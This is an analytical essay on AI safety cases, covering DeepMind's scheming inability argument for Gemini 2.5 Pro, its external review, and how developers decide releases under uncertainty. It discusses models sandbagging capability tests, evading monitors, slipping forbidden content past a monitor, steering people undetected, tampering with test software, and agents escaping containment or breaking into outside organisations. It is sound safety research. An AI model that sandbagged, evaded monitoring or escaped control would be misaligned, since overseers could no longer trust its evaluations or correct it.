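All these calculations need probabilities, which many safety engineers distrust. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) found little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually offered an example in which their technique gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible ones. Practitioners seem to share the concern. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?* and found a preference for qualitative methods such as peer review. The interviews are better evidence of what engineers prefer than of which methods work, but engineers are unlikely to change their decisions because of a method they don't trust.

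Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the numbers are for comparison. They want reviewers to check the logic first, so that no calculation can make up for a bad inference. According to Barrett and colleagues, they also advise caution about absolute values and would use such calculations mainly for less critical systems. In the cyberattack example, a developer might have time to resolve only one of two doubts. Barrett and colleagues suppose that resolving the doubt about monitoring would raise 0.6 to 0.85, and that resolving the one about the shutdown protocol would raise 0.8 to 0.9. The product would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.20 in the second, so the developer should address monitoring first if the effort is similar. This ranking is more trustworthy than the 0.17 because, under the product rule, the first change multiplies overall confidence by 1.42 and the second by 1.13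 whatever the other five numbers are.

But comparisons can mislead too. When the doubts are summed, the result is 0 before and after either improvement, so the method can't rank the two improvements. A thorough safety case with fifty claims may also score worse than a careless one with five.

People who have to decide despite these doubts may have nothing better than rough numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and contested, but when doing nothing is also an option, decision-makers have to use them. Carlsmith defends numbers more modestly, arguing that "5%" is easier to disagree with productively than "a significant risk". His exchange with Soares supports this, since without the numbers it would have been much harder to see which premises they disagreed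 about.

Someone who can't put a credible number on a premise about values can still calculate how probable it would need to be. If a developer wants 95% confidence in an argument that depends on this premise and five others, and the other five have a combined probability of 97%, the developer would need to be about 98% sure that the system has no harmful goals. A reviewer may have no idea whether the right figure is 70% or 90% and still be confident that the evidence doesn't justify 98%.

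## Replacing the premise about values with one that can be tested

A developer who can't show that her system has no harmful goals can try to write a safety argument that doesn't depend on its goals. For example, she could argue from what the system is able to do:

1. To cause severe harm deliberately, this system would need certain abilities.
2. It lacks at least one of those abilities.
3. So this system will not deliberately cause severe harm.

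This version has the same conclusion as the running safety argument and is also valid. Neither premise is about values, and the developer can test the claim about abilities by giving the system tasks that require them. But she has to know which abilities severe harm requires, and she has to keep testing the system, because AI systems gain abilities quickly.

### Four kinds of safety argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into four kinds. It defines a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths.

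| Kind | What the developer argues | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. | Her tests cover the routes to catastrophe and bring out the system's full abilities, and it won't gain the missing ones while in use. |
| Control | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe under her restrictions. | The restrictions hold even if the system does its best to get round them. |
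| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. | It behaves well in reliable tests across many circumstances, and will go on doing so. |
| Deference | AI advisers judge the system safe. | The advisers' judgements about safety are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers, and they consistently give their best judgement. |

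A developer who argues from inability or control doesn't have to establish what the system's values are. She assumes that the system, or somebody using it, might try to cause a catastrophe, and argues that the attempt would fail. A trustworthiness argument still needs a premise about the system's values, and Clymer and colleagues think that defending such an argument for advanced systems will probably take fundamental advances in research. An argument from deference needs a premise about the AI advisers' values instead, because the advisers have to be honest as well as competent. Checking their values may be easier if they are simpler than the main system, but simpler advisers may also be worse judges.

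Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four kinds of argument roughly in the order of the table as systems become more powerful. If they are right, the arguments that avoid the premise about values will be the first to fail, leaving them unusable for the more powerful systems, whose values matter most.

In the version of the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists ways the system or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing held them back. The team then designs proxy tasks that the system should be able to do if it could carry out those plans. The developer trains the system on these tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and it still fails. Besides showing that the system fails, the developer has to argue that the training would have brought out the ability if the system had it, that the system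 won't acquire the ability while people are using it, and that the red team was about as inventive as the people and systems it was imitating. Clymer and colleagues think this last claim could be difficult to justify. Users may connect the system to other software, called scaffolding, that makes it more capable than the red team expected.

They describe sixteen example arguments across the four kinds and rate each for how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would work for very powerful systems. No argument gets the top rating on all three.

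### Means, motive and opportunity

In their advice on what companies should report about unreleased models, Delaney and colleagues distinguish between a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. A model has the means if it has the technical ability to cause the harm, including the ability to do so covertly. It has a motive if it is inclined to cause the harm, and an opportunity if the company's access controls, monitoring and other safeguards would let it do so undetected. Deliberate harm requires all three, so a developer who could rule out any one of them with certainty could ignore the other two. A developer making an inability argument claims that the model lacks the means. In a trustworthiness argument, the claim is that it lacks the motive, and in a control argument, that it lacks the opportunity.

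Since nobody can rule out means, motive or opportunity with certainty, Delaney and colleagues recommend evidence on all three. This gives the developer a multi-legged argument like those in the previous section. Suppose she is 90% sure that her model lacks the means, 80% sure that it lacks a motive and 90% sure that it lacks an opportunity. If her doubts are independent, the chance that she is wrong about all three is 1 in 500. But a model that was very good at deception might fail ability tests on purpose, behave well in an alignment audit and evade the monitors, so her doubts are probably not independent and the true figure would be higher.

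Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to be the most likely to erode. They consider arguments that it lacks the opportunity strongest when people regularly attack the safeguards to test them. They think arguments about motive will probably matter most in the long run, because a very capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity. A developer who argues from inability is therefore postponing the question about values, which may still be sensible while researchers look for better ways to answer it.

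### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intend. In outline, the argument is:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
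2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here is a model's ability to act without its human and automated overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and the setting they work in, using those facts to get things done, and looking for more.

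The argument is valid because its conclusion can't be false while both premises are true. If the conclusion were false, the model could cause severe harm by scheming. It would then have both abilities, by the first premise, which contradicts the second premise. Logicians call this form modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P).

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, the developer only has to show that her model lacks one of them, which is much easier than showing that it lacks both. Suppose she is 80% sure that it lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and that these doubts are independent. She can then be 96% sure that it lacks at least one, but only 64% sure that it lacks both. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, she would have to rely on the 64% figure.

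DeepMind based the claim about stealth on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to do either. DeepMind cited the views of experts for the claim about situational awareness.

The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, a model had to spot an opportunity for sabotage, take it and cover its tracks. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program missed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. In most of the awareness tests, a model could complete its task only if it realised that it had to change a configuration file, and models mostly failed. The results were less reassuring in a test of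 steering people towards a bad decision, which models did undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

### What the outside reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

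The reviewers' objections include all three kinds of defeater described earlier. The rebutting defeaters are historical cases in which employees caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. The undermining defeaters are reasons to doubt the evidence. For example, DeepMind's human comparison scores came from very few people, and its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

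The undercutting defeaters, which attack the step from evidence to claim, weaken the argument most. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check for much the same thing, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. The tests also mostly examine the model on its own, whereas a deployed model has tools, a memory and instructions full of information about its surroundings. A model that couldn't work out where it was might still learn this from its prompt.

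Sandbagging is a more basic problem because whether a model would fail a test on purpose depends on its values, and the inability argument was supposed to replace the premise about values. As the reviewers point out, it would be circular to reply that a model without situational awareness cannot fail deliberately, since the tests were meant to establish that the model lacks situational awareness. Sandbagging could also spoil both sets of tests at once. In the illustration above, the developer's 96% confidence that her model lacks at least one of the abilities could then fall to nearly 80%.

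Training the model on the proxy tasks, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, is a partial answer to sandbagging. A model that still fails after training on many successful demonstrations probably can't do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated. The reviewers found no attempt in DeepMind's case to rule out sandbagging by this or any other means. Such training would have made the case considerably stronger.

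To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings instead of numbers, because the probabilities seemed too subjective and the tests overlapped. The scale ran from strong confirmation through moderate and weak confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
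| The model does badly on the tasks. | Moderate | Moderate |
| Failing the tasks is a good sign that a model lacks the relevant ability. | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in real use. | Weak | Weak |

The support weakens towards the bottom because other explanations fit the same failures. A model might have failed an awareness test because it was bad at using tools or gave up too early. It might also be unaware of its situation in a single short session but work it out over several weeks. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 90% chance of failing as it did if it lacked the ability, and a 60% chance if it had it. Its failures would then raise the probability that it lacked the ability from 50% to only 60%.

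The tests therefore count in DeepMind's favour, but not enough to justify "almost certainly". The reviewers didn't set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they didn't find that it was.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' main counter-examples are two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, based on an estimate that they could reach £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

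DeepMind had left the threshold for "severe harm" open, saying that society should decide it. The reviewers replied that nobody can review a claim without knowing what it covers, and they set their own threshold at $1 billion of losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half the required amount, but CrowdStrike passes the threshold, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen.

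Both cases were also accidents. DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm, so its claim about employees makes more sense if it means they can't cause severe harm *on purpose* unless they are extremely stealthy. An accident doesn't directly refute that, because nobody was trying to hide anything.

It does make the claim less plausible. If an honest mistake can pass through a company's checks and do more than a billion dollars of damage, a saboteur could cause similar damage by making the same kind of change deliberately, and would have to hide the intention only until the update went out. A human saboteur usually wants to avoid prison, so she has to stay hidden afterwards, which takes much more stealth. A misaligned AI system might not care about being found out after the damage was done.

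However, we can't tell from the two accidents how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. Software companies make enormous numbers of changes, and people remember the CrowdStrike update because it was the one that got through. A saboteur with only a few attempts might well fail, but an AI system could have many more, as DeepMind acknowledged.

In an appendix, the reviewers briefly mention a case that fits DeepMind's argument better. A trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid enormous bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. The reviewers say this didn't take top human-level stealth, but they don't explain why, and DeepMind could reply that the trader must have been unusually good at hiding things. Overall, the examples refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. The narrower claim that its argument depends on may still be true, but it requires much better evidence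 than a short comparison with employees.

### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.

One of the three argues that DeepMind's tests can't establish inability, citing sandbagging, narrow coverage and several other problems. The reviewers think any one of these problems would defeat the case if it were strong enough, but the problems differ in how much they show about DeepMind's argument in particular. The reviewers say that engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody can establish this by testing behaviour alone. That seems right, given how many clean trials the 3/*n* rule would require, but the same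 objection applies to every AI safety case that relies mainly on such tests. The finding that nine of the eleven tests were variations on one idea is more specific to DeepMind's case, and DeepMind could fix this by making the tests more varied.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind didn't say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could switch it off. AI systems can produce more than people have time to read, and reviewers get tired or come to trust a system that is usually right. The test in which models steered people's decisions is another reason not to rely on those people as a safeguard.

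The remaining objection is that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. If a developer tests one version of a model and then updates it, the results may no longer hold. An internal model might also help write the software that tests its successors, and a misaligned model could tamper with that software.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a "risk case", similar to a counter-case, that regulators would review alongside the developer's safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This is a reason to find out why the Ministry rejected risk cases before reviving them, but it is a weak objection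 to counter-cases, which only test whether the developer has proved her point.

### DeepMind's side

DeepMind may not have intended its argument to justify a release. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. The model's published documentation cites it, which suggests some role in the decision, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a real deployment decision. If it was only a demonstration of how such an argument might look, it is unfair to complain that it lacks, say, a full description of who at Google would use the model.

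DeepMind was also unusually open about the weaknesses. It had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, including sandbagging, the noisy human scores and the possibility that companies would oversee AI systems less strictly than people. The reviewers praise it for this and for publishing the tests, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. However, DeepMind said that the case would hold in the near future despite these doubts without estimating how large they were or explaining why they were acceptable.

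Some of the reviewers' criticism is about form. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create, and they list departures from the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation as faults. For example, DeepMind argued that the model lacks one ability *or* the other. The guidance discourages this kind of step, but it is logically valid. The reviewers' better objection is that a model with only one of the abilities could still do severe harm, for instance by persuading staff to relax their oversight, which is a reason to doubt the first premise.

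The main claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was a mistake whatever the document was for, because it isn't limited to scheming. Apparently DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. But the argument in the text covers only scheming, so the claim should be limited to scheming too.

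### Starting from the hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, think the trouble starts earlier, with how AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case. In established industries, engineers begin by identifying hazards (possible sources of harm). They eliminate the ones they can, reduce the risk from the rest, record what risk remains, and ask somebody with the authority to accept it. They start while designing the system and continue until they retire it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, test it for dangerous behaviour and argue from the results. The researchers say an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests.

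They also find it odd to define the relevant harms by size alone. Giving a system the wrong goal is a well-known hazard, but a safety case that considers only catastrophes seems to treat a wrong goal as a hazard only once it has done billions of dollars of damage.

The review of DeepMind's case shows what a hazard analysis can add. DeepMind considered how a model might do harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. When the reviewers asked more generally how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, they found several routes that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher testing an agent mistakenly gives it a privileged account and open internet access, and the agent finds passwords and sets itself up outside the company. The reviewers published this scenario in April 2026, before the news that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations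 during tests. Those incidents differed from the scenario, but they also involved tests that failed to isolate the agents.

The same method can produce a risk argument without a premise about values. The reviewers describe how a company might come to rely too heavily on AI, and their description amounts to this:

1. As an AI system proves itself, staff will give it more safety-relevant work and check it less.
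2. As they check it less, they will lose the understanding they need to notice and correct its mistakes.
3. Uncorrected mistakes in such work could cause severe harm.
4. So there is a realistic prospect of severe harm even if the system has no harmful goals.

Researchers could check the first two premises by observing companies. The reviewers call this sort of scenario highly plausible if there is no robust oversight, though their main evidence is similar drift in other industries. The conclusion is much weaker than the original risk argument's. Careless reliance on AI could crash many computers, but that is no reason to expect a system to try to disempower anyone.

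It is less clear how well the older methods work for AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when engineers have a precise specification, a stable design and known ways for the system to fail. Developers of large AI models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a business that builds a product on somebody else's model may find that the model has changed without notice. Lee and colleagues conclude that the traditional approach is insufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues might agree, since they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. The reviewers' examples show that an incomplete list of hazards can be useful, but a developer can't treat the list as proof that she has thought of everything.

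### How long an inability premise lasts

DeepMind expected its argument to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months. It generally sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model doesn't reach the threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. This assumption is reasonable if abilities grow steadily and the gap between the threshold and the dangerous level is wide enough. But it turns the inability premise, which started as a testable claim, partly into a forecast.

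The premise is also a forecast that the developer's own work undermines because, as the reviewers observe, the abilities behind scheming are mostly ones that customers want. An agent is more useful if it understands its situation, plans several steps ahead and can tell what people are thinking. The premise can fail even without a new model, since better scaffolding or a longer memory may give an existing model abilities it lacked in testing.

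New abilities can also undermine the claim about what severe harm requires. DeepMind acknowledged that a model with superhuman skill at coding or hacking might cause harm without alerting its overseers, even if it wasn't especially stealthy. In April 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic thought wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. This isn't evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different company's model from the year before. But anyone who reused DeepMind's argument for a model like Mythos Preview would have to explain why the model would need top human-level stealth when it might be able to break into the computers monitoring it.

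Delaney and colleagues recommend that a company update its safety case within 14 days if a model's means, motive or opportunity has increased since the last report. That would help only if the company noticed the increase and could still undo what the model had done.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they adapted DeepMind's case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its robots' software. They withdrew the warrant about oversight and raised three challenges about timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's abilities during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. For example, if a test in March reveals that the agent can deceive the people who review its code, the company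 can switch the agent off the same day, but robots sold in January may still be running code it wrote next to human workers.

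## Deciding while a key premise stays unverified

Someone who can't see the coin under the cup may still have to decide whether to bet that it shows heads. If a win pays $1 and a loss costs $1,000, she should refuse even if she is 99% sure of heads. She can refuse without thinking that the argument for heads is unsound. Similarly, a reviewer can say she can't tell whether a safety argument is sound, but the company will still either release the system on Monday or not.

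### A threshold for release

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and that a catastrophe would cost *L*, while holding the system back brings neither. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of release is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

which is positive only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. It is about 9% if *L* is ten times *B*, and about one in a million if *L* is a million times *B*.

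A reviewer often doesn't need to know *p* precisely. If she is sure that *p* is between 0.5% and 10%, and *L* is a thousand times *B*, narrowing that range can't change her decision. The premise about values matters to her only if it could move *p* across the threshold. For example, the best audit in the earlier table left a 0.6% chance of misaligned goals. If such goals were the only possible cause of catastrophe, the developer could release the system only if they had less than about a one-in-six chance of causing one.

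Anyone who decides to release a system has made a judgement about *B* and *L*, even if nobody can measure them, and the formula can make that judgement explicit. A developer who would accept a 1% risk is treating the catastrophe as at most 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, which is hard to believe if the catastrophe is human extinction. The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses the developer counts. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it counts only its own money, its threshold will be much laxer than that of the people who would bear the rest of the damage.

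### When the probability itself is unknown

Suppose the reviewer can say only that *p* lies between 0.01% and 3%. With *L* still a thousand times *B*, the value of release varies enormously across that range:

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of release |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | +0.90*B* |
| 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.17% | −0.73*B* |
| 1.5% | −14*B* |
| 3% | −29*B* |

She could use her best estimate. The average of the two ends is 1.5%, while the geometric mean, which treats each tenfold change as equally large, is 0.17%. Both are above the threshold, so she would hold the system back. But she may have reasons to think the low end is much more likely. If the true figure must be one of the two ends, she should release the system only if she thinks the 3% figure has less than about a 3% chance of being right. She would release it if she were 98% sure of the low figure but hold it back if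 she were 96% sure, and few people can judge their confidence that finely.

Or she could choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Holding back gives 0 and release might give −29*B*, so she would hold back. She wouldn't have to weigh one end against the other, but her decision would depend entirely on where she set the upper end. Moving it from 0.09% to 0.11% would flip her decision, though she might have learned almost nothing. Holding back could also have a terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that the system would have stopped, and then the rule would reject whichever option someone could imagine leading to the worse disaster.

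In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, the risky option could lead to something unacceptable, and she cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The possible outcomes must also be realistic. Decisions about powerful AI plausibly meet the first two conditions, but the third is disputed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, and someone who agrees with him would care a great deal about the gains.

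Finally, she could wait and gather evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 3%, and otherwise it is 0.01%. Releasing the system now has an expected value of about −5*B*, so she holds back. A perfect test would have a four-in-five chance of showing the low figure, and she could then release the system for a gain of 0.90*B*. The test is therefore worth 0.72*B*, minus whatever she loses by delaying.

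Real tests are worth much less. An audit that flags 90% of high-risk systems and 10% of low-risk ones would be worth only about 0.07*B*, because a clean result would still leave a 2.7% chance of the high figure, just inside the limit. If the audit caught only half of high-risk systems, a clean result would lower that chance from 20% to 12%, but she would hold the system back whatever the audit found, so it would be worth nothing to her.

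OpenAI chose to wait in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would keep its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after setting stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. The new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Better containment lowers the probability of catastrophe whatever the model's values are, so waiting can help even if nobody learns anything about those values.

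### Who has to show what

A developer who gains from a release and also runs the tests will be tempted to treat missing evidence as good news. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that the law put the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators would set a limit for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to present evidence that the risk was below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. By the formula above, the first limit corresponds to a loss of control being about 100,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. The list doesn't give a time period, which matters a lot because a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century.

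Wasil and colleagues use nuclear regulation as one of their models. In the United States, reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman insisted that this was no guarantee of safety unless somebody completely understood the erosion. Similarly, a year without serious incidents doesn't guarantee safety if an AI developer can't explain why there were none.

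One of their suggestions is to test whether she understands her models. Testers would give her two models that behave identically in a set of situations, one of which follows instructions only when it infers that somebody is watching. She would have to tell them apart using only their internals, and then perhaps do the same with 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. This is a good test, but in 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from the detailed study of network internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

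In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) applies the same idea to research papers. Because some harms would be irreversible, he thinks reviewers should examine every safety claim as though it were false and demand stronger evidence the worse a failure would be. He doesn't propose a numerical standard, because alignment researchers lack the accident records and well-understood kinds of failure that allow aviation engineers to set one. He proposes a code with eight principles, including one calling for independent verification, and a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could use. The code is meant to make safety claims easier for others to check, and it doesn't certify that any system is safe.

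Navaie scored ten alignment papers to see how far current research falls short. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% interval for the proportion of papers that cite such a check is 0 to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common. He is probably right, but he was the only scorer, ten papers is a very small sample, and a new paper may cite no replication because nobody has had time to attempt one. He plans a study of at least 30 papers with a second scorer.

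Navaie goes too far when he warns that "an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". A pass is evidence of deception only if deceptive systems pass more often than honest ones. They might, if honest systems make mistakes that deceptive ones avoid, but then a failure would count as evidence *against* deception. A reviewer who treats both results as signs of deception sets a standard that no developer could meet.

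Developers object that the burden is impossible to meet because nobody can prove a negative. Taken literally, this is a poor objection, since people establish negatives all the time, for instance that there is no elephant in the room, and Wasil and colleagues ask for a low probability rather than a proof. But looking around a room is a very good way to detect elephants, and no comparable method exists for harmful goals. Navaie himself accepts that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system. Putting the burden on developers may therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems until research improves. Supporters of the burden can accept that consequence, but they should acknowledge it openly.

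Delay also does harm, which people who ask for more evidence sometimes overlook. If AI could cure diseases, some people will die waiting for the cures. But the threshold already includes these lives in *B*, and a delay usually loses only part of *B*. Suppose waiting a year would lose 5% of *B*. If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 20,000. A developer who thinks a year of safety work would lower the probability by less than that must think that safety work achieves very little or that her system is already extremely safe.

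Sceptics about AI risk can also demand proof from people who predict catastrophe. That's fair when the question is what to believe. Someone who claims that AI *will* destroy humanity needs as much evidence as a developer who claims that her system won't, and neither has verified the premise about values. But to ask the developer to hold back, a critic needs only a good reason to put the risk above the threshold, which may be just 0.1%. This difference in what each side must show comes from the stakes, not from any rule of logic that favours pessimists. It would shrink or reverse if stopping were the drastic choice, as it would be with a system that hospitals depend on.

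### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold falls as *L* grows. If *L* were a trillion times *B*, a risk of one in a trillion would be enough to stop a release, and anyone could block any project by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, a name coined by Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's telling (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can raise the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

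One reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. But people can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall below the cut-off. A developer who made 100 releases, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, could ignore every one of them and still run a total risk of about 0.5%. Another reply is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be. Pascal's mugger can then no longer win by endlessly raising the stakes, but somebody has to choose the ceiling, and losses beyond it would hardly count.

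Others accept that a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh a certainty. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are harder to believe. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why this view is difficult to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving a thousand for certain. If one keeps cutting the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplying the number of lives, each step looks like an improvement, but after about 1,400 steps the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. To avoid preferring that gamble to the certainty, one has to either refuse some step, giving up an enormous gain for a slightly higher chance of success, or deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better.

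None of these replies to Pascal's mugging has won general agreement. But the problem concerns tiny probabilities, and most of the figures in the debate about AI aren't tiny. Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe was more than 10%, and even 0.1% isn't tiny in the relevant sense. People fasten their seat belts on trips with far less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash, and nobody considers that unreasonable.

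The objection does defeat one kind of risk argument, which says that even a one in a trillion chance of extinction would justify stopping. Stopping might also have a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction, say by depriving people of a system that would have prevented another disaster. Without evidence that one of these chances is larger, they give no reason to prefer either choice. Nobody can estimate such small chances anyway, since the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed would be far greater.

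### What developers committed to in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's reason as being that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals raced ahead.

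This replaces an absolute standard with a comparison. Let *r* be the probability that a rival causes a catastrophe if Anthropic holds back, and let *p* now be the total probability from all companies if it goes ahead. Ignoring any benefit from the rival's system, going ahead is better if

*p* < (*B* + *rL*)/(*B* + *L*).

If *r* is 1% and *L* is a thousand times *B*, *p* can be as high as about 1.1%. This limit is higher than 0.1% because it includes the 1% risk that exists without Anthropic, to which the company may still add only about 0.1 percentage points. The argument allows more risk from the company's own systems only if taking part makes its rivals' systems less dangerous.

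Amodei argues that Anthropic's safety practices influence other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. To defend the new policy, Anthropic would have to show that the interest it creates in safety practices outweighs its encouragement to race. Outsiders can at least partly check this because it is a claim about companies.

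On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and for longer if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as believing that AI can be built safely and saying that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would therefore keep building AI by default unless evidence of danger changed that belief. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, and asks for a much better safety case.

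According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei wants laws that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and let authorities block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days.

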